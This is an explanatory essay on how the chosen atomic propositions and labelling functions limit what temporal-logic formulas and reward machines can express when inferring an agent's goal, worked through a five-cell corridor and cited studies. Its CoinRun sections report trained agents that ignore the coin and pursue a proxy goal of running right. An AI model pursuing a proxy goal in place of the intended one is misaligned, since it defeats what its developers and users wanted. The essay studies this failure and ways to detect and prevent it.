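# How the choice of atomic propositions limits the goals that temporal logic and reward machines can express

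## Propositions, labelling functions and the goal languages built on them

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system changes over time. Computer scientists developed it to specify and check hardware and software, and roboticists and machine-learning researchers now also use it to write down goals. For example, "keep returning to the kitchen and never cross the wet floor" becomes a formula that a stretch of behavior either satisfies or violates. A reward machine specifies a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It is a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through the task and emits rewards along the way.

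Temporal logic and reward machines express time and order precisely, but for everything else they rely on atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements such as "the agent is on the coin". Someone has to choose the list of propositions and define when each one is true, and a formula or machine can't refer to anything outside that list. The choice matters a great deal when researchers watch an agent and search for the goal that best explains its behaviour, because the search can only return goals that the list can express.

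### From states to labels

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent's environment in reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. That probability does not depend on earlier states or actions.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 1 and can step left or right; a step into a wall leaves it where it is. A coin lies in one of the cells, always cell 5 during training. A state is a pair, the agent's cell and the coin's cell.

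*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) defines an atomic proposition as a statement that is either true or false and contains no simpler statements. The set of all atomic propositions is the vocabulary, written AP. The corridor has two, `coin` ("the agent is on the coin") and `right_end` ("the agent is in cell 5"). They are atomic relative to the goal language. A programmer may well compute `right_end` from coordinates, but a formula cannot refer to the coordinates.

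The link between states and propositions is the labelling function L. In the form that Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) use in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, it is a map

L: S × A × S → 2^AP

where 2^AP stands for the set of all subsets of AP. L takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the set of propositions true of that transition. This set is the label. Two propositions allow four labels: the empty set ∅, {coin}, {right_end} and {coin, right_end}. Many authors label states alone, which is enough for the corridor. Labelling transitions also leaves room for propositions about actions, such as "the agent has just vacuumed".

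A labelling function groups together states that have the same label. Tumova and colleagues give the example of a robot on an office floor, where eight propositions, including `kitchen`, `lab` and `wifi`, divide the floor plan into regions. The training corridor has only two groups, cells 1 to 4 with the empty label and cell 5 with the label {coin, right_end}.

As the agent moves, L turns its trajectory into a sequence of labels, the label trace. Tumova and colleagues record a new label only when the label changes, and note that others sample at regular intervals. The choice affects what "next" means. If the agent walks straight to the coin, a trace that records only changes begins ∅, {coin, right_end}, so the coin comes "next", whereas a trace that records every step has three empty labels before the coin. The corridor example will use one label per step.

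### Formulas and machines over a label trace

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and a few operators that refer to later positions in the trace:

- X φ ("next") holds at a position if φ holds at the one after it.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
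- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. Classical LTL is defined over infinite traces, but recordings of behavior end, so most inference methods use a finite-trace version. For an agent that runs forever, "infinitely often p" (GF p) and "from some point on, always p" (FG p) are different goals. On finite traces, both mean that p holds at the last step, as Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*.

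The goal of reaching the coin is the formula F coin.

A reward machine expresses the same goal in the form of an automaton. Xu and colleagues define it as a tuple (V, v_I, 2^AP, ℝ, δ, σ), with a finite set V of machine states, an initial state v_I, labels in 2^AP as input and real numbers as output. The transition function δ: V × 2^AP → V gives the next machine state, and the reward function σ: V × 2^AP → ℝ gives the reward. Two states are enough for the coin goal. In v₀, the agent has not yet reached the coin. Any label that contains `coin` moves the machine to v₁ with reward 1, and any other label leaves it in v₀ with reward 0. After reaching v₁, the machine stays there and outputs 0 at every step.

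Suppose the agent steps right five times, the last time into the wall:

| Step | Move | Label | F coin satisfied so far? | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | ∅ | no | v₀ → v₀ | 0 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | ∅ | no | v₀ → v₀ | 0 |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | ∅ | no | v₀ → v₀ | 0 |
| 4 | 4 → 5 | {coin, right_end} | yes | v₀ → v₁ | 1 |
| 5 | 5 → 5 | {coin, right_end} | yes | v₁ → v₁ | 0 |

The formula gives one result for the whole trace, while the machine gives a reward at every step. Steps 4 and 5 have the same label but different rewards because the machine is in a different state at each step. Using states lets a reward machine make reward depend on the past. For example, it can reward an agent for entering an office only if the agent has already picked up coffee.

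### Inferring a goal when the vocabulary is fixed

To infer a goal from behavior, a method generates candidate formulas or machines, scores each against the observed label traces, and usually chooses the smaller of two with the same score. The simplest way to generate candidates is to enumerate them. Over the corridor's vocabulary, the smallest are `coin`, `right_end` and their negations. Putting X, F or G in front of each gives twelve more, for a total of sixteen. Suppose an observer has recorded the acceptable trace in the table and an unacceptable one in which the agent paces about in cells 1 to 4 and every label is empty. A candidate is kept if it is true of the acceptable trace and false of the unacceptable one. For example, `¬coin` is rejected because it is true of both traces, and `G coin` is rejected because it is false of both. Only `F coin` and `F right_end` remain, and they are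 equally short.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) automates this process. Its program enumerates formulas from small to large and keeps those consistent with the examples. It then picks two of the remaining formulas that classify some trace differently and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. In experiments with a simulated teacher and 36 target formulas, the program found every target when it compared all competing formulas. It needed fewer than seven questions on average beyond ten initial examples, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. Roy and Huang fix the propositions beforehand, and their worked example has two, `pickup` and `deliver`.

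In the corridor, this learner could decide between the two formulas with one question, by showing the teacher a trace containing the label {right_end} alone. But the method also has a setting that admits only traces the environment can produce. If the coin is always in cell 5, the environment can't produce a trace with that label, so under this setting the program would treat the two formulas as equivalent and discard one without asking the teacher. The method's guarantee of finding the target also assumes that the target is in the class it searches, which contains only formulas over the chosen AP.

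Someone who only watches an agent usually has no examples of unacceptable behaviour, and too many formulas fit the acceptable examples. Gupta and colleagues give the trace {p}, {p}, {p}, which satisfies "always p", "eventually p" and "p at each of the first three steps". It also satisfies the formula "true", as does every other trace. Preferring short formulas doesn't exclude "true", because it is already short, so methods that learn from good examples alone need some way to favour formulas that rule out other traces.

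Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, compare the agent with one that acts at random. Their measure, the violation cost, is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one must delete from a trajectory so that the rest satisfies the formula:

Viol_φ(τ) = min over N of Σ_{t ∈ N} γ^t

Here N is a set of time steps, counted from 0, whose deletion makes the trajectory τ satisfy φ, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The corridor trajectory has cost 0 under F coin. Under G coin, if the agent stays on the coin from then on, the first three steps must be deleted, which gives a cost of 1 + γ + γ², or 2.71 for γ = 0.9. A good formula has a low cost for the observed agent and a high one for the random agent. "True" has cost 0 for both, so it is not a good formula by this measure. The second objective is the number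 of symbols in the formula. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines formulas over many generations to search for the best trade-offs between the two objectives.

Kasenberg and Scheutz supplied the propositions in both of their test domains. The first has a single proposition, `good`, and a demonstrator who always takes the action "try", which brings about the good state one time in a hundred. When candidate goals were scored only on the states visited, 18 of 20 runs returned the absurd goal "always false" and two returned the correct G good. When they were scored on the chosen actions, all 20 runs found G good. The second domain, a vacuum-cleaning robot, has two propositions about the state (`batteryDead` and `roomClean`) and one for each of five actions. The search never recovered the formula that had produced the behavior, G((X vacuum) U roomClean), and instead returned simpler ones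 such as G roomClean. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the simpler formulas arguably better descriptions because they generate identical trajectories. That seems fair as a description of the behavior, but it also means that behavior may fail to single out a goal even when every proposition in that goal is available.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, instead compute a probability for each candidate formula. They restrict the candidates to a template with three parts: some propositions always hold, some subtasks are eventually completed, and some subtasks come before others. Choosing a formula then means choosing subsets. The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8 and draws the ordering at random. The likelihood favors demanding formulas. A formula with N clauses has 2^N possible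 patterns of true and false clauses, and only one of them has every clause true, so each demonstration that satisfies two rival formulas doubles the odds of the longer one for every extra clause. A single violation, however, outweighs four satisfying demonstrations. Favoring demanding formulas is nearly the reverse of preferring short ones, and it addresses the same problem as the random agent, because a demanding formula that all the demonstrations satisfy is unlikely to fit by luck.

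Their main real-world test was setting a dinner table. It used 17 propositions over motion-capture data: eight for whether each piece is in its correct place, eight for whether the meal requires each piece, and one for keeping the wrists clear of a centerpiece. Even these 17 propositions allow about 200 million formulas: 2 choices for the centerpiece clause, times 2⁸ for the pieces, times 394,353 ways to arrange eight pieces into separate ordered chains. The program therefore samples 10,000 formulas instead of listing them all. With the prior built on such chains, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. One analysis of all 71 demonstrations added a spurious rule, fork before spoon, which only four demonstrations had broken.

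For simulated air-combat exercises, Shah and colleagues drew up 11 propositions with the help of experts, such as "assigned target hit" and "either strike aircraft shot down". Nobody knew the true formula, so they compared the program's verdicts with a mission commander's. On a standard accuracy measure (F1, where 1 is perfect), the program scored between 0.67 and 0.88 on three mission objectives, against 0.48 to 0.53 for neural networks, though with only 24 simulated missions. The raw data include up to 36 aircraft, but as Shah and colleagues note of the dinner table, the difficulty of the inference depends on the number of propositions and not on the size of the raw state. This largely explains why people accept a hand-made vocabulary.

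Searches for reward machines follow the same pattern, with size measured by the number of machine states. Xu and colleagues look for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards an agent has received. In *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022) work from expert behavior without seeing the rewards. Their program first finds a machine whose states make the next label as predictable as possible. It then fits rewards with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique for inferring a reward function from expert behavior. In their office gridworld, the reward in each machine state is a weighted sum of the labels, so anything L omits cannot affect the reward. Saqur and colleagues assume that the relevant propositions and L are available, and took both from an existing benchmark with nine features. The program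 learned four fetching and patrolling tasks on which two standard methods failed. One of those methods used the same nine features, so the improvement over it came from memory rather than a richer vocabulary.

### Three separate questions

Current work mostly keeps this division of labor. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) define three propositions for a climate-control system (`hot`, `Occ` for an occupied room, and `AC`) before the search begins. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) also starts from a fixed vocabulary and a known labelling function. The success rates of such methods mostly measure how well a search does once someone has picked suitable propositions. The 11 air-combat exercises are a partial exception, since no one could check them against a true formula.

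*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) notes that much of the literature assumes that the temporal specification is known and that the agent can observe the propositions in it. It adds that many earlier methods drop only one of these assumptions. If the specification is unknown, a method must determine how the propositions combine, whether as F coin, G coin or a longer formula. If the agent can't observe the propositions, the method must ground them by determining, for example, in which states or images `coin` is true. Which propositions exist is a separate question, because a program can only learn where `coin` holds if it has a symbol for it.

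The three are easy to confuse because a failure in any of them can lead to the same wrong conclusion. Suppose an observer concludes that the corridor agent's goal is F right_end when the agent was actually trying to get the coin. The vocabulary may have lacked `coin`, L may have made `coin` true in the wrong cells, or both may have been correct and the search chose the wrong one of two equally short formulas.

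## What a fixed vocabulary rules out, and what a larger one costs

More searching can't make up for a missing proposition. If two trajectories have the same label trace, every formula over the vocabulary is true of both or false of both, and every reward machine over it gives them the same rewards. This limits what any method that works from labels can conclude.

### One label trace, one verdict

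Suppose L assigns the same label trace ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ_T to two trajectories. Then every temporal logic formula is satisfied by both trajectories or by neither, which we can prove by induction on the formula's structure. An atomic proposition p holds at position i exactly when ℓ_i contains p, and ℓ_i is the same for both trajectories. Now suppose φ and ψ each have the same truth value on the two trajectories at every position. Whether ¬φ or φ ∧ ψ holds at position i depends only on φ and ψ at i. Whether X φ holds depends only on whether there is a next position and whether φ holds there. Whether φ U ψ holds depends only on φ and ψ at i and later positions, and F and G are abbreviations for formulas with U. So every formula has the same truth value on both trajectories at every position, including the first, where its truth value determines whether the trajectory satisfies it.

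For reward machines, the proof is by induction on the time step. The machine starts in state v_I in both runs. If it is in the same state v before step t in both runs, it reads the same label ℓ_t, emits the same reward σ(v, ℓ_t) and moves to the same next state δ(v, ℓ_t). The rewards therefore match at every step, however many states the machine has.

Some formula always separates two different finite label traces. If they differ over p at position i, the formula made of i − 1 copies of X followed by p is true of one trace and false of the other. If one trace only extends the other, a formula that requires the extra position is true only of the longer one. Temporal operators and machine memory can therefore separate any two different traces, but not two trajectories that produce the same trace. If an environment rewards two such trajectories differently, no reward machine over that vocabulary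 can reproduce the rewards. This kind of contradiction is used to test for a missing proposition.

Some methods replace the true-or-false verdict with a number called robustness, which measures how far a trajectory is from satisfying or violating a formula. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* gives the example of a robot that has to switch on a light. If the proposition `light_on` scores +1 when the light is on and −1 otherwise, then F light_on scores −1 both for an arm that moves toward the switch and for one that moves away from it. A proposition with a continuous margin, such as the distance to a target, can rank two trajectories with identical labels. This does not contradict the theorem, because the distance is information that the label leaves out.

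The five-cell corridor shows how much the labels leave out. If the coin is in cell 5 and the vocabulary contains only `coin`, combinations of propositions can define just four of the 2⁵ = 32 sets of cells: the empty set, cell 5, cells 1 to 4, and all five cells. They cannot express "the agent is in cell 3". Adding time helps, but many cell sequences still share a trace. If any cell may follow any other, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 cell sequences of length five. Each step has one of two labels, so these sequences produce at most 2⁵ = 32 traces, and 4⁵ = 1,024 of them produce the trace with five empty labels. In the actual corridor, where the agent can move only one cell at a time, a larger share have the same trace. Of the 32 ways to take five steps from cell 1, 29 never reach the coin, and all 29 produce the same trace.

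If we remove the coin from the corridor but keep the vocabulary, `coin` is false everywhere, so every label is empty. An agent that walks to cell 5 and stays there then has the same trace as one that pushes against the left wall for the same number of steps, so no formula or machine over {`coin`} can distinguish them.

A gap like this can stay hidden because a trace has a length even when all its labels are empty. Suppose every agent in the recordings walks straight to the right, entering cell 5 at step 4. A reward machine with five states can count steps, advancing on any label and emitting a reward of 1 at the fourth. On these recordings, it gives exactly the same rewards as a machine for reaching `right_end`, so an observer could easily conclude that {`coin`} was enough. In a seven-cell corridor, the rewards no longer match. The agent enters the last cell at step 6, but the machine still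 emits its reward at step 4, when the agent is two cells short. The machine would also have rewarded an agent that stood still for four steps, but the recordings contained no such agent.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The corridor is a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2018. In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used the game to show that an agent can keep its skills in a new environment while pursuing a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

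The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was then moved to random reachable places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents went for the coin far more often when it had been placed at random in just 2% of the training levels.

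An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, so a trained agent's score has to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and pits, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so their agent may have been weakly drawn to the coin.

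Suppose an observer records this agent and searches for its goal over the vocabulary {`coin`}. In the training levels, every successful run ends at the coin, so the search returns F coin. In the test levels, going by the 59% figure, roughly three in five label traces contain `coin`. Under Shah and colleagues' likelihood, which penalizes violations heavily, F coin would score lower than a formula that requires nothing. A search that penalizes violations less would keep F coin and treat the agent as one that tries to collect the coin but often fails. No search over this vocabulary could return "go right", because a run to the far wall, a fall into the first pit and a minute of jumping on the spot all produce only empty labels and differ at most in length.

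A formal test by Langosco and colleagues shows the benefit of including the goal an agent actually pursues among the candidates. In a simple gridworld, they computed the probability that a trajectory came from a goal-directed agent rather than from a fixed rule for reacting to nearby cells. Their candidate goals included every accessible square. A walk to the goal's former position received a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a walk to its actual position. The test could detect pursuit of the wrong goal because that goal was one of the candidates. If the intended goal had been the only candidate, the same walk would have counted as a poor attempt to reach it.

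An observer of CoinRun probably needed more than the proposition `right_end` to describe what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues put a wall that the agent could pass through at the end of the level. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the learning system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. So the policy seems to have followed a direction while the critic responded to a place, a difference nobody would have known about from the training levels. `right_end` describes the critic fairly well, but the policy calls for a proposition about movement, such as "the agent has just moved right".

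Later work has mostly looked for ways to prevent the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues gave a proprietary algorithm 50 test levels without any rewards, and it produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person picked between two example images, and an agent trained on the chosen function collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary, but the procedure does separate two steps, using the unlabelled levels to distinguish the possible goals and the person's answer to choose between them.

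### Propositions that are always true together

Suppose the observer of the corridor does think of `right_end` and adds it. Because the coin is always in cell 5, `coin` and `right_end` are true at exactly the same moments in the data, though they differ in meaning. By the same induction as before, replacing any occurrence of `coin` in a formula with `right_end` leaves the formula's verdict on every recorded trace unchanged. A formula that mentions `coin` m times therefore has 2^m versions with the same verdicts and the same length. Methods that must also learn the labels face a further ambiguity, because they can swap the names of symbols.

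Some programs discard the rival formula without reporting it. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that stores a table of each formula's truth values at every position of every sample trace. If two formulas have the same table, the program keeps only one. This is sensible when the task is to find some formula that separates good traces from bad ones, since either will do. But `coin` and `right_end` have the same table from the start, so the program drops one of them at the first step and never uses it in a larger formula. Which one it keeps depends on the order in which it lists its propositions, so anyone who reads the output as the agent's goal is relying on that order.

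One might think that any recording in which the two propositions differ would settle the matter. It need not. Put the coin in cell 3 and let the agent walk from cell 1 to cell 5. The trace is now

∅, {coin}, ∅, {right_end}

and the propositions are no longer coextensive. Yet F coin and F right_end are both true of the trace, because the way to the right-hand end leads over the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing for a true goal and a proxy goal if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If the agent starts in cell 1 and the coin is in cell 3, the level is non-distinguishing, because the quickest way to the right-hand end is also the quickest way to the coin. If the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 1, it has to choose between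 them. If it goes right and stays there, F coin is false of the trace and F right_end is true. To tell the two goals apart, an observer needs situations like this, in which pursuing one means neglecting the other.

Such situations may be rare in ordinary data, and their rarity also affects the agent's training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid environments while varying the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal. With levels drawn from a fixed distribution, agents kept pursuing the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two of the environments and about 1% in the third. To counter this, they trained agents on levels with high regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. An adversary looks for such levels and replays them often. In a maze where the cheese usually lies in one corner, agents trained this way went for the cheese even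 when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. But this method needs the true reward to measure regret, and an observer trying to infer the goal doesn't have it. The observer can still look for a situation where two candidate goals call for different behavior, much as Roy and Huang look for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. This requires the vocabulary to already contain the propositions for both goals.

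### A perfect reward machine, for some labelling function

One well-known theorem may seem to promise that a suitable reward machine always exists. It comes from Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, who use reward machines as memory for agents that see only part of their environment. A machine is perfect, in their sense, if its state is a sufficient summary of the past:

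Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o₀, a₀, …, o_t, a_t) = Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, x_t, a_t)

Here o_t, a_t and r_t are the observation, action and reward at step t, and x_t is the machine's state. Given the current observation, machine state and action, the rest of the history does not help predict the next observation and reward. An optimal policy that uses only the current observation and machine state is then optimal for the whole problem.

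The theorem shows that a perfect reward machine exists "with respect to some labelling function L" for every environment with finitely many reachable belief states. A belief state is a probability distribution over the true states given everything the agent has seen so far. The proof constructs L to suit the environment. It uses one machine state for each belief state and one proposition for each action-observation pair, so the labels record everything the agent does and sees. The theorem does not guarantee a perfect reward machine for a labelling function fixed in advance.

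Removing one proposition from Toro Icarte and colleagues' own example makes a perfect machine impossible. In the cookie domain, three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear at random in the red room or the blue room. The original vocabulary has seven propositions: four for which area the agent is in, one for a cookie in the same room, one for having just pressed the button, and one for having just eaten a cookie. A machine with four states is perfect for this vocabulary. Suppose the button proposition is removed, and one agent presses the button and walks to the door of the red room, while another bumps into a wall instead and then takes the same walk. Their label traces are the same, so any machine is in the same state for both, and their observations at the door are also the same. But the first agent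 has an even chance of finding a cookie in the red room and the second has none, so no machine over the remaining six propositions can make the right prediction for both.

A search can also fail when the vocabulary is adequate. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a world in which an external force pulls the agent down until it presses a button that switches the force off. A simple perfect machine exists over two propositions, one for the button and one for the cookie. Their search may miss it because it selects machines that narrow down which labels can come next, and pressing the button changes only how likely the next events are, not which ones are possible. A better search objective would fix this, but the cookie example that lacks a proposition for the button can be fixed only by adding one. They say that having to choose the propositions may be an obstacle to using their method, and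 they leave automating that choice to future work.

### What more propositions cost

The construction in the proof suggests including everything in the vocabulary. For the corridor with a fixed coin, that means one proposition per pair of cell and action, or ten in total. The number of things a goal language can express grows very quickly with n, the number of propositions, so even a vocabulary this small may cause problems.

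| n | Possible labels, 2^n | Conditions on one moment, 2^(2^n) | Ordered instructions with five events, n⁵ | Transition functions for a two-state machine, 2^(2 · 2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 243 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,024 | about 4.3 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | 3,125 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

A condition on one moment is a Boolean function, defined by the labels that make it true. Each new proposition squares the number of such conditions. Ordered instructions have the form "eventually p₁, and after that eventually p₂", and so on, with repetition allowed. For M propositions and K events, there are M^K such instructions, as *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* points out. A robot-learning method that needs at least one training example per instruction would therefore need at least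 M^K examples, and the paper gives this as its reason for keeping formulas out of training.

Searches that begin with small formulas avoid most of this growth. In a grammar with X, F, G, "and" and "or", where each operator or proposition counts as one symbol, two propositions give 20,458 formulas of size 7, and eight give 878,152, about 43 times as many. The count depends far more on formula size than on the number of propositions. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) bounds the number of formulas of size at most k by (4|Σ| + 20)^k, where |Σ| is the number of basic symbols. This bound is polynomial in |Σ| for a fixed k, but exponential in k. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024) shows that, in a restricted family of formulas, capping the number of two-place operators such as "and" makes the count polynomial in both the size and the number of propositions.

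Running times follow the same pattern. Neider and Gavran's program, introduced in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018), uses a solver for propositional logic to find a smallest formula that fits the data. On targets of size 7, Roy and Huang measured average times of 22.4 seconds for a solver-based search and 8.8 seconds for plain enumeration. Bathie and colleagues report that exponential growth prevents enumeration from going far beyond size 8. At that point their own tool, BOLT, stops building new temporal formulas and combines the stored ones with "and" and "or", which made it more than 100 times faster than the previous state of the art on 70% of the benchmarks. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), running time depended mainly on the complexity of the formula and the number of traces, rather than on the length of the traces. None of these timings isolates the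 number of propositions, so the effect of a larger vocabulary on running time has to be estimated from the counts. The effect may be stronger for reward machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues' search evaluates every machine that differs from the current one by a single transition, and they warn that this may become impractical as the set of propositions grows.

Because size is so expensive, a well-chosen extra proposition can make a search cheaper. Suppose the corridor's vocabulary has five propositions a₁ to a₅ for the agent's cell and five more, c₁ to c₅, for the coin's cell. These can define "the agent is on the coin" wherever the coin lies:

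F((a₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (a₂ ∧ c₂) ∨ (a₃ ∧ c₃) ∨ (a₄ ∧ c₄) ∨ (a₅ ∧ c₅))

The formula has 20 symbols, which is far too long to find by enumeration. BOLT might still assemble it from five pieces of the form F(a₁ ∧ c₁), but most searches would return a shorter formula. With `coin` as an eleventh proposition, the same goal takes two symbols. So a vocabulary may express a goal that no practical search over it will find. The long formula would also fail in a corridor of seven cells, where the one using `coin` would still work.

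The remaining problem with a larger vocabulary is that more formulas fit the data by accident. A formula whose verdicts were coin flips would agree with ten labelled traces with probability 1/1,024, so about 20 of the 20,458 formulas over two propositions would fit by luck, and about 860 of the 878,152 over eight. These figures are only a rough guide because real formulas overlap heavily, but they suggest that the problem is manageable if one can obtain more labels. Each further labelled trace would halve the number of accidental fits, so five or six would offset the move from two propositions to eight. This is consistent with how few questions Roy and Huang's program needed. Someone who can only watch cannot ask such questions, and if `coin` and `right_end` always occur together in the environment, even a million more recordings will not rule out either one.

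### Can a vocabulary be neutral?

A small vocabulary builds in assumptions, and a very large one is impractical. Philosophers have also given strong reasons to doubt that any choice of vocabulary is neutral, or that a rule such as "prefer the simplest goal" would work whichever vocabulary is chosen.

Nelson Goodman's best-known example, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman argued that whether "grue" is an artificial compound with a date hidden in it depends on the language one starts from.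 If "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) are the basic words, then "green" is the compound, and its definition needs the date.

The corridor has its own version. Let `coight` be true when the agent is on the coin in a five-cell corridor, or at the right-hand end of any other corridor. Let `roin` be the reverse, true at the right-hand end of a five-cell corridor and on the coin in any other. In a vocabulary with `coin`, `right_end` and `five` ("the corridor has five cells"), the definition of `coight` is

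(five ∧ coin) ∨ (¬five ∧ right_end)

In a vocabulary with `coight`, `roin` and `five`, the definition of `coin` is

(five ∧ coight) ∨ (¬five ∧ roin)

The two definitions are equally long. Given the same recordings, a search that prefers short formulas will return `F coin` in one language and `F coight` in the other, so a goal's simplicity depends on the choice of atoms. `coight` matters in practice because an agent that collects coins in its training levels and heads for the far end everywhere else behaves much as the CoinRun agent did.

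Satosi Watanabe reached a similar conclusion by counting. He set out his ugly duckling theorem in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969): if every possible property counts equally, any two distinct things have the same number of properties in common. In the corridor, we can treat each of the 32 sets of cells as a property. Cells 4 and 5 appear together in 2³ = 8 of these sets, because each of the other three cells may be in or out. Cells 1 and 5 also appear together in 8. By this measure, cell 4 is no more like cell 5 than cell 1 is, and an ugly duckling is as much like a swan as two swans are like each other. Judgments of similarity therefore require some properties to count for more than others. In a goal language, the list of atomic propositions gives some properties more weight, since a property on the list takes one symbol to express and any other takes several.

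Goodman's own solution was to trust predicates with a good record of past use. W. V. Quine gave a more naturalistic answer in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). He argued that people are born with a sense of which things are alike, and that "green" fits this sense while "grue" does not. The sense is a fair guide to the world because natural selection favored creatures whose expectations tended to come true, and science has since corrected it where it misleads. Quine claimed only that our kinds are good enough, not that they are neutral.

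The reason covers human observers in the world that shaped them. It gives much less assurance about the categories that a trained network uses, and experiments suggest that these can vary. In one of their mazes, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested maze agents on pairs of objects that varied in color and shape, and these agents tended to favor shape. Their preferences were fairly orderly, and a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The preferences also depended on training history. Features that an agent had learned to seek in a first stage of training still had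 some influence after a second stage with a different target. An agent may have something like Quine's sense of similarity, but an observer has to measure it and can't assume that it matches a human one.

Peter Gärdenfors later developed a more formal criterion in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He places objects in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and size, and suggests that a natural property occupies a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. Green is a convex region of color space. Grue jumps from one region to another at a date, so it fails the test. A critic can object that the result now depends on the choice of dimensions, as it previously depended on the choice of predicates. Still, the criterion is a usable bias, and it excludes `coight`. The corridor can be described with three dimensions, for the agent's cell, the coin's cell and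 the corridor's length. `coin` is then the plane on which the first two are equal, which is convex, while `coight` consists of pieces of two different planes and is not convex. But `right_end` is the plane on which the agent's cell equals the corridor's length, so it is convex too. The criterion therefore doesn't settle the choice between `coin` and `right_end`, which is the one the CoinRun observer faced.

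## Learning the region where a proposition holds from demonstrations

The smallest way to relax a fixed vocabulary is to keep the list of propositions but learn where each one is true. An engineer might tell a program that a robot's task involves three box-shaped regions without saying where the boxes are. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents a method that infers the boxes, and the formula that connects them, from recordings of someone doing the task. The journal version, *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (2021), gives a fuller account.

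All the recordings show successes. Chou and colleagues point out that asking a demonstrator to fail, for example by dropping a fragile object or crashing into obstacles, can be unsafe. Their method instead assumes that the demonstrator keeps some quantity low, such as distance travelled, while satisfying the formula. If the demonstrator takes a detour, the method infers that the formula required it.

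### A region with adjustable edges

A proposition p is true in state x when

g(η(x), θ) ≤ 0

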